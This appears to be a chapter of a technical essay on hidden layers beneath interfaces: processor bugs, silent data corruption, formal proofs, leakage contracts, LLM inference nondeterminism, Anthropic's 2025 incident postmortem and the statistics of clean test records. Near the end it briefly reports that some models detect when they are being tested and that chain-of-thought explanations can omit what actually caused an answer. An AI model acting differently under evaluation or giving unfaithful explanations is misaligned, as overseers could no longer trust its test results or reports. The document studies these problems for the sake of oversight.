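Even if every circuit produces clean bits, the designers may have connected the circuits wrongly or filled a table with the wrong numbers. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, was adding the reciprocals of certain prime numbers when some of his results came out wrong. He spent months ruling out his own program and other parts of the computer before he blamed the Pentium, Intel's newest processor.

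The Pentium worked out each quotient a few bits at a time, using a built-in table to choose the next digit. Five entries were 0 when they should have been 2. Most divisions never used them, but 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 came out as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years. IBM made different assumptions about how people used spreadsheets and estimated once every 24 days. Intel eventually offered to replace the processors, and it set aside $475 million for the cost.

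Testing could not have ruled out such a bug, since there are up to 2¹²⁸ pairs of double-precision numbers to divide. A proof can cover them all. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* (Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann, 1998) gives a computer-checked proof that division on one of AMD's processors rounded correctly.

Intel went further with its Core i7 processor, making proof the main way of checking the part that carries out arithmetic and other operations. It dropped its usual testing of that part's design altogether. The work took about 20 person-years (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*).

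### Silent data corruption

This kind of proof covers a design, but an individual chip can fail to match its design. *SiliFuzz* (2021) distinguishes logic bugs, which affect every chip made to a design, from electrical defects, which affect only one or a few chips. Electrical defects are a common cause of silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware gives a wrong result without signaling an error.

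In one case at Facebook (now Meta), a program that unpacked compressed files was losing some of them. Engineers eventually traced the losses to one core of one processor. When computing the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, the core returned 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1⁵² right. The program used this result as the size of a file, so it treated the file as empty and skipped it. Because the fault was in the processor, nobody could have found it by reading the program's source code.

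*Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls processor cores like this one "mercurial". They pass the manufacturer's tests and then occasionally miscalculate. Most system software is written as if a core either works or stops, so it isn't equipped to handle one that keeps running and produces wrong results. If the defect is in one small component, a minor change to a program can greatly change how often errors occur.

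Estimates of how many machines have such defects vary. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an analysis by Meta that found silent corruption on about 1 in 1,000 machines. Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors* cites Alibaba's figure of 361 defective parts per million, or about 1 in 2,800. The companies may have tested differently, so the two rates may not be comparable.

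*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports tests of processors already known to be faulty. They produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 50 days. That is rare by human standards but frequent for hardware. The rate is far higher than radiation causes, and the errors recurred on the same chips.

Suppose a company has a million machines with one processor each, 1 in 1,000 processors is faulty, and each faulty one makes a mistake every 50 days. The company would get about 20 silent errors a day. This estimate is rough because both rates come from detected defects. Measuring the rate of silent corruption is a contradiction in terms, according to Computer Architecture Today, a blog on processor design. In chips used to train language models, standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices,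 according to *SDCs in the Wild*.

Stored data is easier to protect than calculations. A disk system can calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on all the data in a block, and store it with the block. If the data later gives a different checksum, something has changed. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* describes a study by the storage company NetApp of 1.53 million disks over 41 months, which found more than 400,000 mismatches. The controller that managed the disks missed about 30,000 of them, and the system found these only when it scanned its stored data for errors.

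This works because stored data should stay the same. A new calculation has no earlier result to compare against, so the only general check is to repeat it. Repeating it on the same core may repeat the mistake, as when Rump's expression gave the same wrong answer at three levels of precision. Using a different core is safer, but it roughly doubles the computation required.

Operators therefore also test the cores themselves. SiliFuzz, Google's tool for this, generates test programs using software that imitates a processor. Programs that exercise many parts of the imitation are likely to do the same on a real chip. The tool runs them on many machines and looks for cores whose results differ from the rest. It found four groups of defects in processors from two major manufacturers. Meta (2025) creates conditions that make faults easier to repeat, but says that tracing corruption back to a particular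 device still takes extensive engineering and costly monitoring.

### What proof achieves

Compilers are a good case for judging what proof adds, because researchers have tested verified and ordinary ones in the same way. CompCert is a verified compiler for the programming language C. Its developers proved, with a computer checking each step, that the processor instructions it produces behave as the source program allows.

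*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that generates random but valid C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and checked whether their outputs differed. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

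CompCert also had bugs, but they were in parts that the proof did not cover. In one case, its model of the PowerPC instruction set left out a limit on the size of a number in a certain instruction, so the compiler produced numbers that didn't fit. The proof was valid for the model, which differed from the real processor. After the developers fixed the bugs, Yang and colleagues tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong code, which they could not say of any other compiler they tested.

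In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. The developers had proved their systems correct, but the study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that checked the proofs. None was in the protocols that the developers had verified. Proof had evidently removed the errors that are usually hardest to find by testing and left a much smaller area to search for the rest, though losing data is just as bad for users whichever part of the system causes it.

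The seL4 project publishes the assumptions behind the proof of its kernel, so users know where that area is. The proof assumes that:

- the hardware follows its specification, and nobody has tampered with it or run it outside its operating limits;
- the small amount of code that programmers wrote directly in processor instructions is correct;
- the startup code leaves the kernel in the right initial state;
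- the kernel correctly manages the caches and the processor's stored records of where data is in memory;
- devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either trustworthy or unable to do so.

The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. A mercurial core, which occasionally computes wrong results, would violate that assumption, and the proof would then guarantee nothing about what the kernel did on that machine. Engineers who rely on seL4 can use its published list of assumptions to see what they need to check. For the hardware assumption, they can test the processors or run important calculations twice.

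Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) point out in *Granite* that the security proofs for seL4 and similar systems work at the level of the ISA and do not cover the processor's circuits.

### Leakage contracts

Leakage contracts extend the ISA to cover side channels. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) describes their purpose as dividing responsibility between software and hardware for preventing leaks.

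Neither the program nor the processor can prevent timing leaks alone. A program that waits one second if a secret bit is 1 and 100 seconds if it is 0 will leak the bit on any reasonable processor. A carefully written program can also leak if the processor's timing depends on secrets in a way its manufacturer hasn't disclosed.

*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a simple processor that takes 32 clock cycles to divide, or 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. The shortcut is harmless under the ordinary ISA because the quotient is right either way. But someone who can time the division learns whether the divisor was one of those two values. The dividend doesn't affect the timing.

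Several contracts are possible for this processor:

| What the contract says a division may reveal | Does it cover the leak? | What it means for the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole divisor | Yes | Never divide by a secret |
| Whether the divisor is 0 or 1 | Yes | A secret divisor is safe if it is always 2 or more |
| Only the dividend | No | A program can follow the contract and still leak |

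The contract that mentions only the dividend is unsound for this processor. Under it, 84 ÷ 1 and 84 ÷ 42 look the same because the dividend is 84 in both, but one takes 1 cycle and the other takes 32. The contract that reveals the whole divisor is sound but stricter than necessary, since it rules out some safe programs.

Like observational determinism, the general rule compares two runs of a program. Suppose they start in states a and b. Let C(a) and C(b) be everything the contract allows each run to reveal, and let T(a) and T(b) be the timings an attacker can observe.

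- The chip designer must guarantee that if C(a) = C(b), then T(a) = T(b), as long as the caches and other hidden parts of the processor start out the same.
- The programmer must guarantee that if a and b differ only in their secrets, then C(a) = C(b).

If both guarantees hold, changing the secrets can't change the timing, so the attacker learns nothing about them. The programmer doesn't need to know how the divider works. The designer can replace it with a faster one as long as the new one reveals nothing beyond what the contract allows. IBM's 1964 interface gave designers a similar freedom but didn't restrict leaks.

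When a contract lets the hardware reveal more, designers have more ways to make the hardware fast, but programmers have more to protect. At the other extreme, Guarnieri and colleagues describe a contract under which the hardware reveals nothing. Every program would be safe on a processor that met this contract, but such a processor is hypothetical.

Encryption programmers followed an informal contract for years before anyone wrote one down. They assumed that a processor might reveal which path a program took, which memory addresses it used, and the inputs of any instruction whose running time varied, so they kept secrets out of all three.

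Guarnieri and colleagues proved that a simple processor that doesn't guess ahead satisfies this contract. Modern processors don't, because they can also reveal addresses they used on a path they later abandoned. The researchers also studied several proposed hardware defences against Spectre. These defences are enough to keep an untrusted program from reading data outside its own area if the program contains the usual checks, but encryption software would still need extra protection on processors with these defences.

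### When the contract is wrong

Lau and colleagues give an example of a contract that doesn't match every chip. One formally verified encryption library assumes that multiplying whole numbers always takes the same time, but on some Arm processors and older PC processors the time depends on the numbers. The library's proof is valid, but its assumption is false for those processors, so software that passed every check could still leak information on them.

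Checking the contract against a processor's design can expose such gaps. Lau and colleagues couldn't complete a proof that a small processor of their own satisfied the informal contract. The problem was interrupts, signals that make a processor stop what it is doing and run a special routine. A program sets the routine's starting address by writing it to a register. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to that address, so the address affects what an observer can see. The contract therefore had to list values written to that register among the things a program may reveal.

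Earlier researchers had verified constant-time software down to the ISA without noticing the omission. Lau and colleagues explain that someone working only at the ISA level has no reason to ask the question. It comes up only when someone has to account for every cycle of a real design.

After correcting the contract, they finished the proof and combined it with an automatic check of an encryption program. The combined result doesn't depend on the contract being right, because the contract was only a step in the argument. An error in it would have made the proof or the check fail, or kept the two from fitting together.

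The result still depends on things Lau and colleagues did not prove, including a model of how memory behaves and about 200 lines of software that translate the design into a standard hardware language. It covers timing measured in clock cycles, but not power consumption or physical attacks. The processor handles only a small set of instructions.

Researchers can also work in the other direction and derive a contract from a processor. In *Synthesizing Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts for RISC-V Open-Source Processors*, Mohr, Guarnieri and Reineke (2024) started with 762 possible leaks, such as "a division reveals its divisor". They simulated pairs of slightly different programs on two processors, Ibex and CVA6, and recorded which pairs took different times. Software then picked the set of leaks that accounted for every difference while flagging as few as possible of the pairs that took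 the same time.

Mohr and colleagues used tests because proof was not yet practical for a processor as complex as CVA6. The tests uncovered leaks that nobody had documented. But the resulting contract will leave out any leak that no test triggers, and programmers who trust the contract will be exposed to that leak.

The processors in most phones and computers are more complex still, and their designs are secret. Reineke notes that proofs of contracts have mostly covered fairly simple open processors. Geier, Hajipour and Reineke (2025) say in *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* that the methods become too demanding to use on industrial designs.

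Intel and Arm now offer a mode that guarantees certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process. This helps programmers who write encryption software, but it doesn't rule out timing differences caused by the processor guessing ahead. According to Reineke, researchers still don't know how to express these modes' guarantees precisely as a leakage contract.

### What the repairs share

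All these repairs depend on a stated promise that is narrow enough to check. A timing leak doesn't violate the ordinary ISA, but a leakage contract defines which leaks are permitted. Programmers have to allow for those, and the manufacturer has to fix any others.

Engineers also need a fault model, an account of what can go wrong and how often. The designer of a synchroniser can measure τ and T and calculate how long to wait, but the operator of a data centre has no fault model as good for defective cores. Computer Architecture Today points out that silent corruption has many causes, whose importance varies over time and from place to place. Without reliable bounds on the error rate, operators can't easily decide how much protection to add. They may recalculate results that were never at risk, or trust a core that has already started to fail.

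Finally, someone has to be able to inspect the layer below. Nicely could see only the Pentium's answers, and it took him months to establish that the processor was at fault. Intel's engineers could look at the table and find the five bad entries. People who use an interface can leave the inspection to others, and few who rely on seL4 have read its proof. An AI system's supervisor could also rely on other people's inspections, but only if those people can examine the system's internals and know what promise they are checking.

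Outsiders can still test a secret design if they have a promise to test it against. Reineke describes tools that run a program twice on a commercial processor, using two sets of data that should be indistinguishable under a contract, and look for differences that an attacker could observe. These tools have found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors, although a clean result would not prove that a processor has none.

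## Low-level leaks in the machinery that runs AI models

AI companies don't promise anything as exact as a leakage contract about a chatbot's replies. A supervisor who keeps every question and reply may still not know whether the same question would have got the same reply an hour later, because the reply depends partly on the layers underneath the model.

### From a question to a reply

Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The model uses these numbers to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Most of this calculation is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums of products. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

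Large models don't fit on one chip, so companies spread them over several. To save time, the chips process many users' requests together in a batch. A routing system decides which servers handle each request, and the servers may use different kinds of chip. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims to give users the same quality on all three.

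Servers usually send a reply a few tokens at a time, and researchers have found that the size and timing of the encrypted messages can reveal a conversation's topic. Some providers now add padding to disguise the size of the messages.

### Why models miscount letters

Tokens hide the spelling of words from the model. Suppose the software splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and passes these to the model as 812, 77 and 4035. Those numbers don't show how many r's the word has. The model can count them only if it has learned from its training text that token 812 contains one r and token 4035 contains two. People rarely write such things down, so a model can write well about strawberries and still miscount the letters in the word.

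The same problem can cause errors in arithmetic. If the software splits 12345 into "123" and "45" but 6789 into "678" and "9", the tokens don't line up by place value the way digits do in columns on paper.

A model can avoid the problem by writing the word with spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token, or by writing and running a short program. Newer models that reason before they answer often do this without being asked, so they make fewer of these mistakes. But they still receive tokens instead of letters, and a model that answers immediately can still miscount. Someone who doesn't know about tokens might wrongly conclude that the model can't count.

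### Why the same prompt gets different replies

Chatbots usually choose at random among the likely next tokens, so their replies vary. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same reply, but in practice the replies often differ.

The underlying cause is that the order of a floating-point sum can change the result. The effect is large in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, because it has only 8 significant bits, compared with 53 in double precision. The next number BF16 can store after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 gives a total of 1, because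 each small number is rounded away when it is added separately.

According to Yuan and colleagues, the order can vary even when the prompt stays the same because a chip does many calculations in parallel, and their order depends on how the chip schedules them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes this explanation and argues that it is incomplete. The lab had a GPU repeat one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time.

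The lab traced the variation to batch size. When a batch is large, each core of the chip can do whole sums for some of the requests. When it is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split each sum among several cores and add up the subtotals. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the amount of traffic can change a reply, although other people's messages don't leak into it. The same set of requests always gives the same set of replies, but each user controls only one of those requests.

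To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each new token depends on the text before it, so one changed token can alter the rest of the reply.

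The lab fixed this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In one part of the calculation, ordinary software might split 1,000 items among four cores in blocks of 250, and change the block size when it uses a different number of cores. The lab's version always uses blocks of 256, which leaves 232 in the last one. With this and similar changes, all 1,000 replies were identical.

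The fix made the system slower. With the ordinary software, a smaller model on one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens. It took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version. The lab had not put much effort into making the fix faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) shows that SGLang, a system for running models, adopted the approach the same month.

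Replies can still change if the company moves the model to another type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes ReproFuse, a system that gives identical results on different kinds of GPU by doing all its arithmetic with fused multiply-add instructions that follow the IEEE standard.

### What this does to benchmark scores

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, but a changed token can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which covered every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The table shows how much the scores varied across set-ups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. FP16 is a 16-bit format with more precision than BF16, and FP32 uses 32 bits.

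| Model | Standard deviation of the score in BF16 (percentage points) | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The largest figure, 9.15 points, is almost three problems out of 30. Since it is a standard deviation, the gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger. Two teams could easily disagree about which of two models is better because they used different hardware. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's score varied by only about 1 point.

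The two DeepSeek models varied most because they reason for thousands of tokens before answering, and the two most probable tokens are often nearly tied. In one BF16 run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". The length of the DeepSeek models' replies to the AIME problems had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens in BF16.

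Repeating the test and averaging the results greatly reduces the differences between set-ups. When Yuan and colleagues let the models choose tokens at random and averaged 64 attempts at each problem, the standard deviation between set-ups was below 1 point for every model and format. Calculating in FP32 also reduces the differences, but it takes about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues therefore proposed LayerCast, which stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses about a third less memory than full FP32.

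Commercial models are much larger than these four and may behave differently. But the advice resembles what Mytkowicz and colleagues recommended for timing programs, which was to vary details that should be irrelevant and see whether the result changes.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Rounding differences mostly replace one reasonable reply with another, but faults in the lower layers made some of Claude's replies clearly worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in time.

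The first was in the routing. From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. Users got worse replies and couldn't tell that their requests had gone to the wrong place. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

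Even that figure understates how many people noticed. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and their later messages were then likely to go there too. The share of misrouted messages peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so customers' experience of the same model varied widely by provider.

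The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. A speed optimisation sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by this fault or the next one.

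The third was in a compiler. Before choosing a token, Claude's software discards very improbable ones. The model calculated its probabilities in BF16, but the compiler for TPUs converted some operations to 32 bits because the chips handle those faster. Two operations could then give different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes discarded the most probable token. Engineers had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround for temperature 0.

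In late August 2025 they corrected the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and this method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results.

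Anthropic confirmed the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. As with Monniaux's floating-point programs, turning on debugging tools could change the behaviour. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use, and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

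### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to a small group first, but none of this revealed the problem in time. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a bad token in the middle of a reply may not change the final answer that a benchmark grades. The scores were also noisy, which made a small drop hard to notice.

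User reports were confusing too, because the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with the routine load-balancing change. Privacy rules often kept the engineers from reading the replies people were complaining about. Users still supplied much of the evidence, and Anthropic thanked them in *Model output quality* (2025), its public page about the incident, for detailed reports that helped to isolate the bugs.

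Anthropic said it would make its evaluations more sensitive and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. That should help with routing faults, which a test on a separate server can't reveal. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known answer.

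Hearn had a point about the compiler bug. A list of the most probable tokens is either right or wrong, even though nobody can say exactly what a good reply is. The same code gave the right list on an ordinary processor, so a test that compared the lists from the two kinds of processor could have caught the bug. But the test would have needed the right batch size, and perhaps the right neighbouring operations, because these also affected whether the bug appeared.

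A similar problem arose in spring 2026 in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning and added an instruction to keep replies short. The third change was meant to make it faster and cheaper for users to resume a session after more than an hour away. It should have deleted old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

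The model itself had not changed, and customers who connected to it directly were unaffected. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. As in 2025, evaluations didn't reproduce the complaints at first. A broader set later showed a 3% drop caused by the instruction about length.

### When training and running don't match

Rounding differences can also disrupt training. Developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. For speed, one program generates the answers and another calculates the weight changes. Both use the same weights and should give every answer the same probability, but their results differ because they round differently.

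Let μ(y) be the probability that the writing program gives to an answer y, and π(y) the probability that the training program gives it. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences can build up. If π were 0.1% higher than μ for each of 1,000 tokens, π(y)/μ(y) would be 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7. Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel. The training program updates the weights as if answers appeared with probability π(y), when they actually appear with probability μ(y), and this biases the updates.

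The standard correction multiplies each answer's influence by π(y)/μ(y), so that answers that turn up too rarely count for more. This removes the bias, but long answers can have extreme ratios, and a few of them can dominate the training. Developers therefore cap large ratios or discard the answers that have them, which brings back some bias.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that common versions of this correction add about 25% to the cost of training. Another drawback is that training still finds the weights that work best in the training program, while customers get replies from the inference program.

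Their remedy was to switch from BF16 to FP16. Both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision, so its numbers are eight times as finely spaced. But its largest number is about 66,000, compared with 3.4 × 10³⁸ for BF16. Developers adopted BF16 because its wide range makes the main stage of training more stable. Qi and colleagues argue that the range matters less by the time reinforcement learning begins, and that a standard scaling method keeps very small values from rounding to zero. Their training runs were more stable and reached better results with FP16 across several models and algorithms.

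Ordinary test scores did not reveal the problem or give any reason to prefer FP16. Before any reinforcement learning, Qi and colleagues' test model scored 29.9% on AIME'24 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32. The difference between the formats became clear when the researchers compared the probabilities that the two programs gave to the same tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab went further and made the two programs agree exactly. It trained one model on math problems in three ways. The model's rewards collapsed partway through training when the lab left the mismatch uncorrected. Training went smoothly with the standard correction, and also with no correction when the two programs gave identical results. This is good evidence, though from a single model, that the mismatch can cause a collapse.

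Researchers disagree about how far precision explains the instability. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows during training and so is not a fixed amount of numerical noise. Its solution is to repeatedly halve the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, without changing the number format. Both accounts may be partly right. Rounding could create the initial mismatch, and large changes to the weights could then push the model into a state where rounding matters more.

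In 2026, researchers were still publishing papers on where the mismatch comes from, including *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* and *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.

### Faulty chips in training

Rounding differences occur even on healthy chips. Large training runs are also exposed to the silent data corruption described in the previous section, which has many chances to occur when thousands of chips run for weeks. In a common arrangement, each group of chips calculates how the weights should change for its share of the data. The system averages these changes and applies the result to every copy of the model, so a mistake on one chip spreads to all the copies.

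The damage depends on which bit is wrong. Suppose a chip should produce 0.01 in BF16. If the first bit of the exponent flips, the value becomes about 3.4 × 10³⁶, and averaging it with correct values from 1,000 other chips won't correct it. An error that large will probably disrupt training so badly that engineers notice. If the last bit of the significand flips, the value changes by only 0.6%, which looks like ordinary rounding. A chip that repeatedly makes small errors of this kind could affect the weights for a long time before anyone suspected it.

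Repeating a calculation on a second chip can expose such errors, but this works well only if fault-free chips give identical results, down to the last bit. If the order of addition can vary, engineers have to tolerate small differences, and they can mistake a faulty chip's small errors for rounding differences. If the software always adds in the same order, any difference points to a fault, at least between chips of the same type.

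## Supervising AI through outputs, explanations and reports

Anthropic's engineers could inspect the servers and compilers used to run Claude, and they still needed weeks to trace the faults of August 2025. Most people who supervise an AI system have far less access and see only its test results, the explanations it writes, the data it produces and its reports on finished jobs. Each of these is an interface that leaves out some information about the system.

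### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a company tests an AI bookkeeping system on 3,000 transactions and finds no errors. It can't conclude that the error rate is zero, but it can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

Let p be the chance of an error on each transaction, and assume that an error on one doesn't affect the others. The chance that n transactions in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

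(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,
so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3,
so p ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result, 3/n, is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same formula to surgeons reading about an operation with no recorded complications, provided there were more than 30 patients.

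For the bookkeeping system, 3,000 trials without an error support a claim of at most 1 error in 1,000. If the company processes 10,000 transactions a day, that rate could still mean ten errors a day.

The formula also works for hours of operation. To support a claim of at most one failure per billion hours, a system has to run for 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) without failing.

Aircraft makers must limit failures of their most critical equipment to one per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered this requirement reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But they argued that nobody could show by testing that software met it.

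*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses a rule for an observer who knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under this rule, the chance that the system will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has survived 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, but only a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it would first have to run for about 115,000 years without failing. This is about a third of the 340,000 years needed for 95% confidence, because an even chance is a weaker claim. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than a century.

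Finding and fixing errors helps less and less as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose testers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure less than quadrupled. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and the rest can cause failures very rarely. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

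### When tests differ from use

These bounds apply only to the kind of work in the tests. If all 3,000 test transactions were domestic invoices, the results put no bound on the error rate for foreign ones. Bloomfield and Rushby say that testers must choose cases at random from an accurate picture of how people will use the system, and that the test equipment must reproduce the real environment. Anthropic's compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes, so a test that used other sizes would never have triggered it. Models may also detect that they are being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in under 5% of transcripts for most models, but in 14.1% for one model under one condition.

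A clean record can also go out of date. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the system could become. Its owners have to watch the repaired version run without failing for a long time before they can trust it as much as the old one. A company that gets a new version of a model every few months would have to start the record again each time, unless it had good reason to think the new version was no worse.

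Computers have become much faster since 1993, so testers can now run far more trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* and thought this had shifted the main source of doubt from the number of tests to the test set-up, including the method for deciding whether each result is correct.

Checking outputs is especially difficult with AI, because many of them have no answer key. Suppose the person or program checking the bookkeeping system notices only a fraction c of its errors. If the system's error rate is p, the checker notices errors at a rate of c × p. A record of n clean trials bounds only that rate, so the bound on p becomes 3/(cn). If the checker notices half of all errors, 3,000 clean trials support a bound of only 1 in 500. If the checker never notices one kind of error, no number of clean trials can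 bound how often it occurs.

The aircraft industry makes up for the limits of testing with other evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers have examined a design closely enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely, instead of only n. They add that a new aircraft type needs much less evidence in its first year, when only a few are flying, and that each year's experience can serve as evidence for the next.

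Bloomfield and Rushby don't think this works for the inside of an AI model. Its behaviour comes from training on examples, and its developers can't explain in detail how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby advise trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can understand.

A developer's good record with earlier models is weak evidence too. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. This estimate is probably optimistic, since it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

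None of this sets a fixed limit on what tests can show. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that other writers had attributed limits to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, when they had said only that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. For an office assistant whose mistakes are easy to correct, 3,000 trials without a failure may be plenty.

### Explanations that omit the cause

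If a model could reliably explain how it reached its answers, its supervisor would understand some of what test results don't show. Many models now write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text before the answer, and many researchers treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 24% of recent papers that build chains of thought into a model or dataset also present them as a way to understand the model. The share was 63% among papers on autonomous systems, though there were only 27 of them.

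To test how complete these explanations are, researchers can ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

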